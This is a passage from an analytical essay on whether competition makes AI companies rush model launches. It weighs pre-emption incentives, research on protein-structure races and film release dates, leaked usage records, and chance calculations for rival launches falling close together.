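ChatGPT therefore clearly belongs on the reported-motive rung of the ladder, above every launch in the previous section's table except the February 2026 launch hour, for which the support is weak. Two news organisations, reporting more than three years apart, heard from insiders that fear of rivals affected the date. Their sources may overlap, so they should not be counted as seven independent witnesses. OpenAI declined to comment to the Times, and both companies declined to discuss their chief executives' rivalry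 with Reuters.

Altman may have been wrong about the danger of Anthropic launching first. OpenAI was racing against a launch that, as far as the public record shows, was not imminent. Anthropic was still holding Claude back, and released it a few months later.

ChatGPT's launch is the best-documented case of release racing, but no rival launched in the same week. A search for launches a few days apart would therefore miss it.

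### The objection that the model already existed

A sceptic can fairly say that Anthropic's rumoured chatbot didn't make OpenAI train anything sooner. OpenAI put a chat window on an improved version of GPT-3, a model from 2020, and released it early as ChatGPT, while GPT-4 still came out in March 2023.

The objection is right about the training, but a trained model isn't necessarily ready, and this one's readiness varied across the three kinds described in the first section. The model was capable enough, although some employees expected people to find it boring. Its safety testing had barely begun when the deadline was set. The computing power available to serve it turned out to be far too small, and ChatGPT had frequent outages in its first two months as a result.

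It's hard to blame the outages on the rush, because nobody at OpenAI expected a million users in a week. With three more months to prepare, the company would probably have built a somewhat larger system that also crashed. The loss of testing time is a more plausible harm, but nobody has reported how much testing OpenAI would have done by March, and the team might have spent most of the extra three months on GPT-4.

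A better reply to the objection is that the launch changed other companies' schedules. The Times reported that Google declared a "code red" and fast-tracked many of its AI products. Rivalry has since changed what companies build as well. Three people told Reuters that around late 2024, after OpenAI's early success with reasoning models, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, moved researchers onto them. These models work through a problem at length before answering. When Anthropic released a powerful update to its coding tool in late 2025, OpenAI put more resources into its own. Like OpenAI's turn towards business customers, these later decisions were about what to build, and they don't show that rivalry brings releases forward.

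### When it pays to go first

Pre-emption can be written as a simple rule. Suppose a company has a nearly finished model and decides every Monday whether to release it or work on it for another week. Let *g* be the gain from another week's work, *L* the loss from being second, and *h* the chance that the rival launches this week. Waiting brings in *g* for certain and costs *L* with probability *h*. The company should therefore release now when

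*h* × *L* > *g*

Suppose another week's work is worth $2 million to a company, and launching second would cost it $30 million. In an ordinary week, the chance that the rival launches, *h*, is 5%. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.05 × $30 million = $1.5 million, which is less than the $2 million gain, so the company waits. If the rival then announces a launch event, *h* is close to 1 in the week before it. The expected loss is now close to $30 million, so the company releases.

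The company can change its mind even if it thinks a rival launch is unlikely. The break-even point is *h* = 2/30, or about 6.7%, where *h* is the company's own estimate of the chance that its rival will launch. A rumour that raises this estimate from 5% to 10% is enough, because it doubles the expected loss to 3. If Altman thought in anything like these terms in November 2022, a false alarm would have had the same effect as a true one.

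By the same arithmetic, launches would bunch up before known events. Suppose many companies have models at different stages of completion, and *L* is 30 for all of them. In an ordinary week, a company releases its model only if another week's work is worth less than 1.5 to it. In the week before a rival's event, it releases if another week's work is worth less than about 30. So all the models for which that work is worth between 1.5 and about 30 come out in the same few days, when they would otherwise have come out over the following weeks or months.

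Those models would be in very different states. Customers would hardly notice the missing week of work if it was worth 2, but if it was worth 25, the company has released a model with serious faults because being second would have been even worse.

The company compares *L* only with what another week is worth to the company itself. Suppose a week of safety testing is worth 2 to the company and 50 to everybody else, because most of the harm from a missed fault would fall on other people. The company still releases as soon as *h* passes 6.7%. This is why people who worry about racing aren't reassured that each company is acting sensibly in its own interest.

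The theory goes back to *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985), which studied two firms deciding when to adopt an invention. The same made-up numbers for Alder and Birch, the invented companies from the first section, illustrate the argument. Both would ideally launch on 1 June. Each week that a company moves its launch forward loses work worth 2, and being first is worth 30. If Birch plans to launch on 1 June, Alder does better by going a week earlier. But then Birch does better by going a week before Alder, and so on. They stop 15 weeks early, when the lost work is worth 15 × 2 = 30 and being first is worth no more than being second.

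Fudenberg and Tirole showed that the threat of pre-emption equalises the two firms' profits in this way, but that the result doesn't generally extend to markets with more than two firms. They also found that if the gain from pre-empting is small enough, both firms can wait and adopt late, which is better for both. In the example, if being first were worth only 1, a firm that launched a week early would lose 2 to gain 1, so Alder and Birch would both keep to 1 June.

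This helps explain the GPT-4o launch. Google can't move I/O, so a company that wants to launch first only has to do so the day before and has no reason to go earlier. If two companies can both change their launch dates and neither can see how far along the other is, their race could bring a launch forward by months. So launches on the eve of a big conference, which are the easiest cases to spot, may be the ones that pre-emption brings forward the least.

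The rule explains the timing of companies that launch second less well. Once a rival has launched, the loss has already happened, so the company has little reason to hurry. Yet OpenAI launched shortly after Anthropic in April, September and November 2026. To explain those launches as racing, one has to add the plausible assumption that losses keep growing for every week a company is behind, perhaps because customers are switching.

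A bigger difficulty is that no outsider knows *g*, *h* or *L*. We can explain an early launch by saying that *h* × *L* must have been large, and a delay for safety work with rivals close behind, such as OpenAI's with GPT-6 Astra, by saying that *g* must have been larger. Because the rule fits both outcomes, it describes an incentive without showing how strong it is. To learn its strength, we need a field where somebody has measured the competition, the speed and the quality.

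### Racing to solve proteins

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Usually they grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and fit a model to the resulting pattern. They can stop when the model is good enough or spend more time on better crystals and a closer fit. Two teams sometimes work on the same protein without knowing how far the other has got, and the first to publish gets most of the credit. All the results go into a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which scores each structure on standard measures of quality that the scientists can't manipulate.

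Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used this database to study how competition affects scientific work. In their model, as in the rule above, a scientist weighs the benefit of more work against the risk that somebody else publishes first. Scientists hurry more when a competitor is likely or when publishing first brings much more benefit than publishing second. The model also implies that scientists should do their most rushed work on the most important proteins, because those attract more teams.

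Hill and Stein analysed 20,434 protein structures. They used facts known before each structure was solved, such as the protein's organism and the number of papers already discussing it, to predict the protein's citations as a measure of its importance. Proteins at the 90th percentile of importance were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th, from a base of around 6%. Scientists also finished the important structures faster and to a lower standard, as the first row of this table shows.

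| Comparison | Time | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Important proteins against less important ones | About 2.5 months faster (11%) | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| The same comparison, minus the pattern among groups that care less about being first | Over 4 months faster (20%) | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
| Survey of 309 structural biologists: a rival is likely, against unlikely | 11 months planned instead of 17 | 3.4% lower on an index of planned checks |

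Adjusting for protein size, in case important proteins are harder to work on, reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth. For a stronger test, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups published papers on only 19% of their structures, against 83% for other scientists, so they had much less reason to try to be first. Difficulty alone should have lowered quality just as much for these groups, but their drop was much smaller. The difference between the two kinds of team, shown in the second row of the table, is Hill and Stein's preferred estimate of the effect of competition.

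The evidence on speed is somewhat weaker than the evidence on quality. When each lead scientist's important projects are compared with the same person's less important ones, the quality gap remains, but the time gap is no longer statistically significant. Scientists can also work quickly without a rival. The structural genomics groups deposited their results more than a year sooner on average, largely because they rarely stopped to write a paper.

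In the survey, Hill and Stein randomly told some scientists that another team was almost certainly working on a similar project and told others that nobody was. The project was imaginary, so the answers may not match what people do. Still, the researchers also surveyed 8,237 scientists across structural biology and other fields, and in every field people planned to finish sooner when they expected a rival. Among structural biologists, the drop for repeating the main experiment and running extra ones was 5% to 10%, larger than for the index as a whole. These checks are probably the nearest thing in the study to safety testing, because readers of a finished paper can't easily tell how many of them the authors skipped.

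Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish, although the winners got more attention. Apparently people rush even when *L* isn't enormous.

### From proteins to AI models

Hill and Stein name three conditions for their results to hold elsewhere. People have to agree on which projects are important, losing has to leave a competitor worse off, and extra time has to improve the work.

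AI companies agree on what's important, since they have all spent 2026 trying to build the best coding model. The cost of losing, *L*, is much less certain and probably depends on the launch. ChatGPT was a new kind of product, and according to Reuters, Anthropic spent about three years catching up. But a company with the best AI model may hold the lead for only a few weeks, unlike scientists, who keep the credit for solving a protein's structure first even after somebody improves on their work. I expect *L* to be large when a company can open up a new market and fairly small when it is releasing an incremental update.

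Another week of safety testing on an AI model will usually turn up more problems, and another week of patching will fix some of them. Extra time does less for the model's basic abilities, which come mostly from a training run that has already finished. If the comparison with proteins holds, rushing should harm testing and repair more than it harms the scores companies announce.

Mistakes are also easier to fix in AI. To improve a poor protein structure, the next team usually has to grow a new crystal and start almost from scratch. Later teams recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality, but Hill and Stein estimate the cost at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. A company that runs a model on its own computers can often correct a fault within days, so it loses less by rushing and is more tempted to do it. A quick fix doesn't help people the fault has already harmed, and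 a company that lets people download the model can't take back the faulty copies.

Nobody can repeat the study's best test on the leading AI companies, because none of them is equivalent to the structural genomics groups. They all have rivals, so there is no evidence of how long Anthropic or OpenAI would spend on a model without any.

Competition cut the time that scientists spent or planned to spend by 11% to 34%. Anthropic and OpenAI each left about ten weeks between their autumn 2026 releases, and a cut of the same proportion would be roughly one to three and a half weeks. That is only a guess at the size of the effect, but a few weeks could be most of a model's safety testing.

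## The view that readiness sets the window and rivalry picks the day

A cut of one to three and a half weeks assumes that a rival's launch makes a company stop work sooner. Under the second explanation, the company already has a finished model that it would release that month anyway, and the rival's plans only affect which day it chooses. Counter-programming would then be a publicity decision with practically no effect on safety.

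### Why a quick answer needs a finished model

A leading model takes months to build, so OpenAI must already have had a trained GPT-6.2 Astra when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, eight days before OpenAI's launch. But the model may not yet have met OpenAI's standards for release. When OpenAI set ChatGPT's deadline, for example, it had a trained model but had done almost no safety testing. The short gaps between launches therefore rule out the idea that one company's launch caused the other's training run, but not the idea that it cut the other's testing short.

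The view also relies on a finished model costing little to hold for a short time. If each day of waiting costs a company *c* in lost sales, and launching beside a rival's event brings extra attention worth *B*, the company will wait only if the event is less than *B*/*c* days away.

In a version of the Alder and Birch example with invented numbers, Alder's model is ready on 1 March, each day of waiting costs Alder $1 million, and the extra attention from launching the day before Birch's event is worth $8 million. If Birch's event is on 6 March, Alder waits until the 5th, giving up $4 million to gain $8 million. If the event is on 12 March, waiting until the 11th would cost $10 million, so Alder launches on the 1st. With these numbers, Birch can delay Alder's launch by at most eight days.

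The real *c* is probably small for the first few days. Customers keep paying for the old model while the new one waits, and the company's own staff can use the new one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, noted that OpenAI had been using both GPT-6.2 models internally. But at the autumn's pace of about one release every ten weeks, a ten-day wait would use up about a seventh of the time before the next model. A company might therefore wait two days for a good headline, but it would need a much stronger reason to wait a month.

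### GPT-4o as a publicity exercise

Search Engine Journal's *Was OpenAI GPT-4o Hype A Troll On Google?* made the publicity case against OpenAI in 2024. It argued that OpenAI had spent weeks drawing attention away from Google's conference and then had little to show. GPT-4o scored 90.2 on a coding test where the older GPT-4 Turbo had scored 87.1, and on a reading comprehension test it did slightly worse than the older model, with 83.4 against 86.0. The article even suspected that the "o" in the name was a dig at I/O. (OpenAI says it stands for "omni".)

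The article treats the unfinished voice feature as a sign that OpenAI timed the launch to hurt Google. That may be right, but it doesn't show that OpenAI rushed the release, since OpenAI held the feature back. The text model it shipped cost developers half as much as GPT-4 Turbo.

Search Engine Journal also concluded that OpenAI "wildly succeeded" in reducing the attention Google got. It gave no count of the coverage, and Fortune thought Google was ahead two days later. The extra attention, *B*, might therefore be quite small. Companies could still chase it, since they act on what they expect to gain.

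### Film studios and the dates of finished films

Film studios have made this sort of decision for decades, often with a finished product. Einav (2002), in *Seasonality and Competition in Time*, explains that the release date matters so much to them because audiences are much larger at some times of year, a film earns most of its money quickly, and studios don't compete on ticket prices.

In 1992, Columbia moved *A Few Good Men* up a week, from 18 December to 11 December, the day Twentieth Century Fox had chosen for *Hoffa*. Jack Nicholson starred in both films. Fox feared losing ticket sales and delayed *Hoffa* by two weeks, to Christmas Day.

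Krider and Weinberg (1998), in *Competitive Dynamics and the Introduction of New Products*, modeled this problem as a game between two studios, each with one film to release. Each studio wants to open early in a busy season, so that its film plays for as much of the season as possible, but neither wants to open against the other. Either both open at the start of the season or one delays, depending on how strong the films are and how quickly their audiences shrink. When either studio could be the one to delay, Krider and Weinberg expect it to be the one with the weaker film. Releases in the summer of 1990 broadly fitted their model.

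Einav (2010), in *Not All Rivals Look Alike*, estimated a similar game from distributors' actual release dates. Einav first estimated how demand depends on the season and on a film's quality and age. In the model, distributors then choose dates one after another, each knowing something about its own film that the others don't. Einav found that releases were too clustered around big holiday weekends, and that box office revenues would rise if distributors shifted some releases by one or two weeks.

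If AI launches work the same way, rivalry should move them by a week or two, which is about the size of the gaps in April and November 2026. Companies might also launch closer together than is good for them. But the film research gets the direction of counter-programming wrong. It predicts that a company with a weaker model will keep away from a stronger rival's launch, as Fox kept *Hoffa* away from *A Few Good Men*, whereas OpenAI chose the day before I/O.

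The difference has a few possible explanations. Someone watching one film on Friday night can't watch another at the same time, but a programmer can try two AI models in an afternoon, and a journalist writing about one will probably mention the other. A rival's event may also work like a holiday weekend, since people are already paying attention to AI. Or the company may care more about spoiling the rival's day than about its own sales, a motive that the models of film release timing leave out.

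Two AI companies can launch at the same time without either having had a chance to avoid it, because they mostly keep their dates secret. Film studios announce theirs far ahead, partly to make rivals move. *Strategic Attractiveness and Release Decision for Cultural Goods*, by Belleflamme and Paolini, compares the contest between studios to a game of chicken, in which each wants the busiest weekend and hopes the others will give way.

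### Announcing a product before it is ready

A company that can't change its release date may still be able to change when it announces the product. In *New Product Preannouncing Behavior*, Eliashberg and Robertson (1988) surveyed marketing managers in various industries, and 51% reported announcing new products before introducing them. Firms with smaller market shares were more inclined to do so. A dominant firm that announces a better product risks losing sales of its current one.

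This risk is smaller for a company like OpenAI, which sells subscriptions. A ChatGPT subscriber who hears that OpenAI has a better model coming has no reason to stop paying, and may have a reason not to switch to Claude. The research therefore predicts that even the biggest AI companies will announce early, especially when a rival is about to launch.

Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001), in *Truth or Consequences*, studied the more dishonest version, vaporware, in which a company announces a product and then delivers it late or never. They modelled a firm that uses such announcements to discourage others from entering its market, then examined product announcements in the software industry. They concluded that some firms did this deliberately, rather than all the late products being the result of unexpected delays. The later *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* studies whether to announce early when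 nobody is sure the new product will sell. An early announcement can then backfire by showing a rival that the market looks promising.

Announcing a model early to scare off rivals makes little sense among the leading AI companies, since all of them are already building much the same thing. Early announcements are probably aimed at customers who are deciding whether to switch. On 3 November 2026, six days before Anthropic launched Fable 5.2, OpenAI published *Accelerating engineering for the physical world*, about using its models to design machines and electronics. In the post's results on an engineering design test, an unnamed "newer internal model" scored 0.875 and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.594. An engineer choosing a tool that week learned that OpenAI had a much better model coming.

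The score came from a working model, so this wasn't vaporware. GPT-4o's voice mode was closer to vaporware, though the live demonstration proved that it existed. In both cases OpenAI could get attention early without releasing anything unfinished.

### GPT-6.2 Astra in use before its launch

Leaks are the most direct evidence that a finished model was waiting for release. At the start of November 2026, an X user called Token Gremlin posted a screenshot of usage statistics from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The menu still offered only GPT-6 Astra, but the statistics attributed about 19.8% of one account's requests to "gpt-6.2-astra". Other users found the same name, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra疑已灰度内测* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The site's follow-up, *OpenAI GPT 6.2 Astra疑似灰测* (2026), dated the first sightings to 31 October and reported that the share varied between accounts. Developers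 guessed that OpenAI was running an A/B test, in which a company quietly sends some requests to a new version to compare it with the old one.

OpenAI hadn't confirmed any of this, and on 6 November EconoTimes' *Codex Usage Records Surface ‘gpt-6.2-astra’ Identifier* (2026) still described the new models as unverified. On 17 November OpenAI released a model with that name. If the records were accurate, GPT-6.2 Astra was already answering customers' requests 17 days before its launch and nine days before Fable 5.2 came out, so any response OpenAI made to Fable 5.2 didn't include building this model.

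The records could be misleading. 凤凰网 argued that a display fault was unlikely because several people had seen the name, but a labelling mistake on OpenAI's side would also have been visible to several people. Leaks about Anthropic from the same weekend proved unreliable. The technology site 爱范儿's *一夜之间，GPT-6.2 Astra 和 Fable 5.5 双双曝光，AI 圈疯狂 11 月要来了* (2026) reported that "Mythos 5.5" had appeared six times in the hidden code of Anthropic's website, while the visible text still described Mythos 5.1. It also reported that a price list in LiteLLM, a tool for connecting to many companies' models, had briefly included a "claude-fable-5-5" in October, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output.

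Anthropic's 9 November release was called 5.2, not 5.5, and cost $8 and $40. Anthropic may have changed the number, 5.5 may be a later model, or it may have been a placeholder. 爱范儿 warned that the videos supposedly made with Fable 5.5 came without full prompts, logs or source code. Since the leaks got one company's version number right and the other's wrong, details such as the 19.8% deserve little weight.

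Even a genuine A/B test would show only that GPT-6.2 Astra worked reasonably well and that OpenAI had chips to run it for some customers, not that the model was ready on safety grounds. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the models' safety tests, on launch day. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI found both models had become easier to trick into answering dangerous requests and adjusted which requests they refuse. OpenAI also concluded that Astra was its first public model to reach the company's "High" level for the ability to improve AI systems. If OpenAI did some of this work after 31 October, then it spent part of the 17 days finishing the model, and the readiness window opened later than the leaks suggest.

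GPT-6 Astra already existed while OpenAI spent several weeks running more tests on it. An outsider who knew only that the model existed might have thought OpenAI was waiting for a good day to release it.

The leaks also gave each company a clue about the other's plans. Anthropic could have seen the Codex screenshots about a week before it launched, and OpenAI could have read about the hidden text on Anthropic's website. Under the pre-emption rule, either leak was a reason to launch sooner. 爱范儿 found users guessing dates from that same week to the middle of November, and a rival without inside information could not have been much more precise.

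### Does a model in reserve show an earlier race?

The main objection to the publicity view is that it starts too late. A company can choose a clever launch day only if it has a model ready, and it may have hurried to get one ready because it expected to need an answer. Rivalry would then have shaped months of earlier work, and the harmless choice of day would be the last and least important part of it. (OpenAI's account of GPT-5.2, in a later section, runs into this difficulty.)

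Research on other products gives the objection some support. In Belleflamme and Paolini's model, two producers decide how much to spend on a film before they choose release dates, and one can secure the better date by spending more. This fits their data on more than 1,500 American films in ten countries over 12 years, in which films with bigger budgets opened closer to the seasonal peaks. Studios would presumably give their most expensive films the best weekends anyway, so the pattern isn't conclusive. *Too Little, Too Early*, an earlier paper by Bayus, Jain and Rao about handheld computers, treats a product's launch date and its performance as a joint decision. In a model like that, a competitor can affect both the product's quality and its launch date.

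But not all of these models imply hurried work. The film producer who wants the best date spends more on the film. An AI company that wants to be able to respond to its rivals could likewise buy more chips or hire more people, and finish sooner without skipping anything. It may not spend any of the extra money on safety testing, though, because testing does little to attract customers.

A company can also have a model in reserve by accident. If it releases every ten weeks and has a two-week readiness window, it will have a finished model waiting about a fifth of the time. Being able to answer a rival within days at any time of year would be much stronger evidence that it held models back on purpose. A company that did so would build its models faster because of its rivals but release them later than it could. Rivalry would drive both choices, but delaying the launch is the opposite of release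 racing.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to conclude that rivalry is harmless. But it also implies that launches a few days apart are poor evidence of racing, because any hurry would have come months earlier.

### Telling the two views apart

Both views predict that rivals will sometimes launch close together. They disagree about what else an investigator would find.

| What to look for | If rivalry sets the schedule | If rivalry only picks the day |
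|---|---|---|
| Size of the date shift | Weeks or months, to a date before the model would have been ready | Days, or perhaps two weeks, within the readiness window |
| Direction of the shift | Earlier | Earlier or later, with some finished models waiting for a rival's event |
| Features missing at launch | The company ships features that don't work properly, or drops planned ones to make the date | The company holds unfinished features back and ships a finished product |
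| Safety testing | The company drops planned tests or finishes them after launch | The company completes every planned test before launch |
| Repairs after launch | More urgent fixes than after launches with no rival nearby | About the same number |

ChatGPT belongs in the middle column because OpenAI brought its launch forward by months and hurried its security testing. GPT-4o seems to fit the right-hand column better, at least for its features. The other cases are hard to place because nobody outside the companies knows the originally planned launch dates, which are needed to measure any shift.

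Missing features are easier to see but harder to interpret, since a company might hold something back because it hurried the launch or because it is being cautious. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it limited access to businesses at first so that they could fix weaknesses in their own systems, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Most customers couldn't use the model that day, for a reason unrelated to whether it was finished.

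Mistakes in a launch announcement are even weaker evidence. OpenAI gave reporters an advance draft of its GPT-6 Astra post, which listed a score of 98.6% on the ARC-AGI-3 reasoning test. Fortune (2026) found that the published version listed 99.99%, and that OpenAI also changed some scores after publication. A spokesperson said that adjustments between draft and final version were normal. Someone may have rushed to publish the post, but the model could still have been ready for weeks.

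The strongest evidence for the first view would be that a company cut its testing short, but this is also the easiest evidence to hide. A system card published on launch day can list every test the developer ran without showing which tests it had planned to run. An investigator would have to compare the testing plan from before the rival's date became known with the tests the company had finished by the morning of the launch.

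## The view that shared calendars and chance explain much of it

According to the third explanation, many launches would fall close together even if companies ignored each other. The previous two both assume that a company that launches around the same time as a rival is responding to that rival.

### What puts companies on the same calendar

Some shared causes work slowly. If a new generation of chips reaches several companies in the same quarter, their training runs can start and finish at around the same time. A new research idea can have the same effect. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Between 30 January and 27 February 2025, four companies made five major launches, including OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's first model with a reasoning mode. But the Chinese company DeepSeek had released its own reasoning model on 20 January, so some of the five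 may have been responses to that release.

These dates come from *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), a study of how bond yields move around AI launches. It lists 31 major launches by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI from November 2022 to December 2025.

Investors can also put companies on the same schedule. The newsletter AINews (2026) pointed out that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, about a week after both it and OpenAI filed registration documents for stock market listings. Two companies seeking the same investors at the same time will both want a recent model to show them. Like new chips, a shared listing season could explain why two launches fall in the same month or quarter, but not on the same day.

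Conferences explain less of the launch timing than they appear to. Andrews and Farboodi tracked six big technology conferences each year, three of which always ended between 10 May and 14 June. If companies saved their models for conference season, launches should cluster in those five weeks. Only three of the 30 launches from 2023 to 2025 came in that period, which is the number expected by chance, since five weeks is about a tenth of the year.

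Holidays have a clearer effect. None of the 31 launches fell between 12 December and 29 January. Fitting a year's launches into the other 45 weeks raises the expected number of coincidences by about 15%. DeepSeek, which isn't among the four companies, released major models during this break, on 26 December 2024 and 20 January 2025.

Companies also avoid Fridays. The launches Andrews and Farboodi studied fell on 30 dates, only two of them Fridays, although with so few dates they couldn't rule out that companies use all five weekdays equally. The preference for certain weekdays looks much stronger in 2026. Evertune's *AI Model Release Tracker* (2026), which also lists smaller models and new product features, gives Anthropic, Google and OpenAI a total of 35 launch days from 1 January to 17 August 2026, counting each company's days separately. Fourteen were Tuesdays, 13 were Thursdays, and eight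 were other days.

Companies that pick the same day may also launch minutes apart, as Anthropic and OpenAI did on 5 February 2026. If two companies each launch at a random minute between 9 a.m. and noon California time, they will launch within half an hour of each other about 31% of the time.

### How many coincidences to expect

SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) counts 13 major releases from Anthropic, 11 from OpenAI, 8 from Google, 7 from Meta and 5 from DeepSeek between early 2023 and June 2026, a period of about 875 working days.

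Suppose Anthropic's 13 launches fall on random working days. Each OpenAI launch then has 13 chances in 875 of landing on one of them. With 11 OpenAI launches, the expected number of same-day pairs is

13 × 11 / 875 = 0.16

and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.16), or about 15%. Five companies form ten possible pairs. Multiplying the two counts for each pair and adding up the results gives 754, so the expected number of same-day launches among all five is 754 / 875 = 0.86. The chance of at least one is about 58%.

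If companies launch only from Tuesday to Thursday, there are 525 days to choose from and coincidences become more likely.

| Days companies use | Anthropic and OpenAI: expected pairs | Chance of at least one | All ten pairs: expected | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any working day (875) | 0.16 | 15% | 0.86 | 58% |
| Tuesday to Thursday (525) | 0.27 | 24% | 1.44 | 76% |

The second row is probably too extreme for 2023 to 2025, when Andrews and Farboodi found many Monday launches, but it is close to the 2026 pattern.

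The calculation assumes that companies choose their dates independently, that every available day is equally likely, and that each company releases at a steady pace. The last assumption is wrong. By SwiftAlerts' count, Anthropic made six of its 13 releases in the final year and OpenAI made five of its 11. Treating that year separately raises the expected number of Anthropic and OpenAI pairs from 0.16 to 0.19, because both companies released most often that year.

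Anthropic and OpenAI have released major models on the same day at least once, on 14 March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released the first Claude. Both also launched models on 5 February 2026, but that counts as a second case only if GPT-5.3-Codex is a major release, and SwiftAlerts leaves out point releases.

The chance of two matches between these two companies is 1% to 3% under the assumptions in the table. But people would have noticed a match between any two of the five companies, and the chance of two or more matches among all ten pairs is 21% if companies launch on any working day and 42% if they launch only midweek.

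Near misses are much more common. Counting seven days on either side of a launch gives a window of 15 days, and the whole period has 1,267 days. Chance alone should therefore produce 143 × 15 / 1,267, or about 1.7, pairs of Anthropic and OpenAI launches within a week of each other. There were at least four:

- GPT-4 and Claude, on the same day in March 2023
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5, three days apart in February 2025
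- Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, two days apart in August 2025
- Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, seven days apart in April 2026

With an average of 1.7 releases, four or more would occur by chance about 9% of the time. This comparison is rough because SwiftAlerts may not count all of these as major releases.

Andrews and Farboodi's list allows a cleaner comparison because it supplies both the launches and the baseline. It contains nine pairs of launches by different companies within seven days of each other. Moving every launch to a random date in the same year would give about 5.2 such pairs on average, and nine or more about one time in ten. Keeping the random dates within each launch's original quarter, to allow for busy and quiet seasons, raises the average only to about 5.7.

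Chance accounts for a little over half of the near misses on this list. Reactions to rivals could explain the rest, but so could shared causes that last only a few weeks. The rest may also be luck, since three of the nine pairs come from one week in November 2025, when OpenAI, xAI and Google launched on the 12th, 17th and 18th.

### What changes when smaller releases count

Including minor releases makes same-day launches ordinary. By Evertune's list, OpenAI had 15 launch days from 1 January to 17 August 2026, Anthropic had 11 and Google had nine. Spread over the roughly 157 working days in that period, they should produce about 2.5 same-day pairs. There were four:

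| Date | Launches |
|---|---|
| Thursday 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Tuesday 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
| Tuesday 30 June | Claude Sonnet 5 and Nano Banana 2 Lite, a Google image model |
| Thursday 9 July | ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks, and a monthly summary of a user's activity in Claude |

All four same-day pairs fell on a Tuesday or a Thursday. If each company's launches move to random weeks but stay on the weekdays it actually used, the expected number of same-day pairs rises from 2.5 to 3.9. The shared preference for these two days is therefore enough to explain all four pairs, including the one on 5 February.

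This calculation is the best single piece of evidence for the third explanation, but it has limits. It covers less than eight months, and Evertune makes mistakes, such as dating Claude Opus 4 to July 2025 when Andrews and Farboodi give 22 May. The calculation also treats a monthly activity summary like a flagship model, so it can't show that companies ignore each other when they schedule their flagships.

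The expected number of same-day launches grows quickly as the definition of a release widens. LMMarketCap's *AI Model Release Tracker* counts every variant of a model and lists 32 OpenAI releases and 16 Anthropic releases in 180 days. If each were a separate launch, about four same-day pairs would be expected by chance. That estimate is too high because variants often come out together. Anyone who calls a coincidence unlikely should say which releases they counted and use the same definition for the baseline.

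### The launches that met no rival

Of the 31 launches Andrews and Farboodi list, 17 had no launch by another listed company within a week. Anthropic, for example, released Claude 2 on 11 July 2023, almost four months after the previous launch on the list and almost four months before the next. Journalists rarely write headlines about a launch with no rival launch nearby, so a reader who learns about launch timing from the news will hear about most of the close pairs and few of the isolated launches, and will overestimate how often rival launches fall close together.

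Reporters and readers also see the launch dates before deciding how short a gap counts as a response. A launch can be called "dueling" when it comes minutes after a rival's, "just one week after" when it comes seven days later, and an "answer" when it comes 67 days later. With a limit that flexible, almost every launch can be counted as a response to another.

The more often companies release, the more launches fall close together by chance. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) counted 67 flagship releases by seven companies and measured the average gap between releases. If releases arrive at random with an average gap of *d* days, the chance that a given launch has another within a week on either side is 1 − e^(−14/*d*).

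| Period | Average gap | Chance of another launch within a week |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 38 days | 31% |
| 2024 | 29 days | 38% |
| 2025 | 14 days | 63% |
| First half of 2026 | 8 days | 83% |

These figures slightly overstate the overlap between rivals, because some of the other launches will come from the same company. Even so, it was unusual in 2023 for another launch to fall in the same week, and normal by 2026. Segreto attributes much of the change to the growing number of companies launching, since no single company releases nearly that often.

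The launches that followed Kimi K3 show how easily normal spacing can look like a response. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash five days later, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 three days after that. Some commentators concluded that American companies keep finished models in reserve to answer competitors. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that the sequence fits this idea but no public evidence confirms it. If launches occurred at random with Segreto's average gap of eight days, at least one would fall in the eight days after Kimi K3 about 63% of the time, and two or more would about 26% of the time.

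Rumours also add to the number of apparent rival launches. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026) describes people online studying hints of coming models as music fans do before an album. On 18 August, for instance, they were discussing signs that Anthropic was testing Fable 5.1 on some accounts. When people constantly expect a new model from every company, nearly any launch will seem to come just before or just after a rival's.

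Chance is a weaker explanation for the first days of September 2026, when four companies launched within three days. At the pace Segreto found for early 2026, about 46 flagship releases a year, four launches would fall within three working days by chance roughly once every two years. Four launches by four different companies would be rarer, perhaps once in five or six years. Such a cluster needs some cause besides chance, but that cause may be OpenAI's delay of Astra for safety testing.

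### A test from research on military timing

More individual cases won't settle how much of the clustering is deliberate. Durante and Zhuravskaya (2018) dealt with the same problem in *Attack when the World is not Watching?*, a study of whether Israel and Palestinian armed groups timed attacks for days when other news would distract the American public.

Durante and Zhuravskaya needed a measure of distraction that neither Israel nor the Palestinians could affect. They added up the minutes that three American television networks gave to their top three stories each evening, leaving out any story about Israel or the Palestinians (described in an earlier version of the paper, Durante and Zhuravskaya 2015). They then compared daily records of deadly attacks from 2000 to 2011 with this figure for the same day and for each of the seven days before and after. They also allowed for the weekday, the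 month, the year and recent attacks by the other side, so that a habit such as attacking more in summer wouldn't look like deliberate timing.

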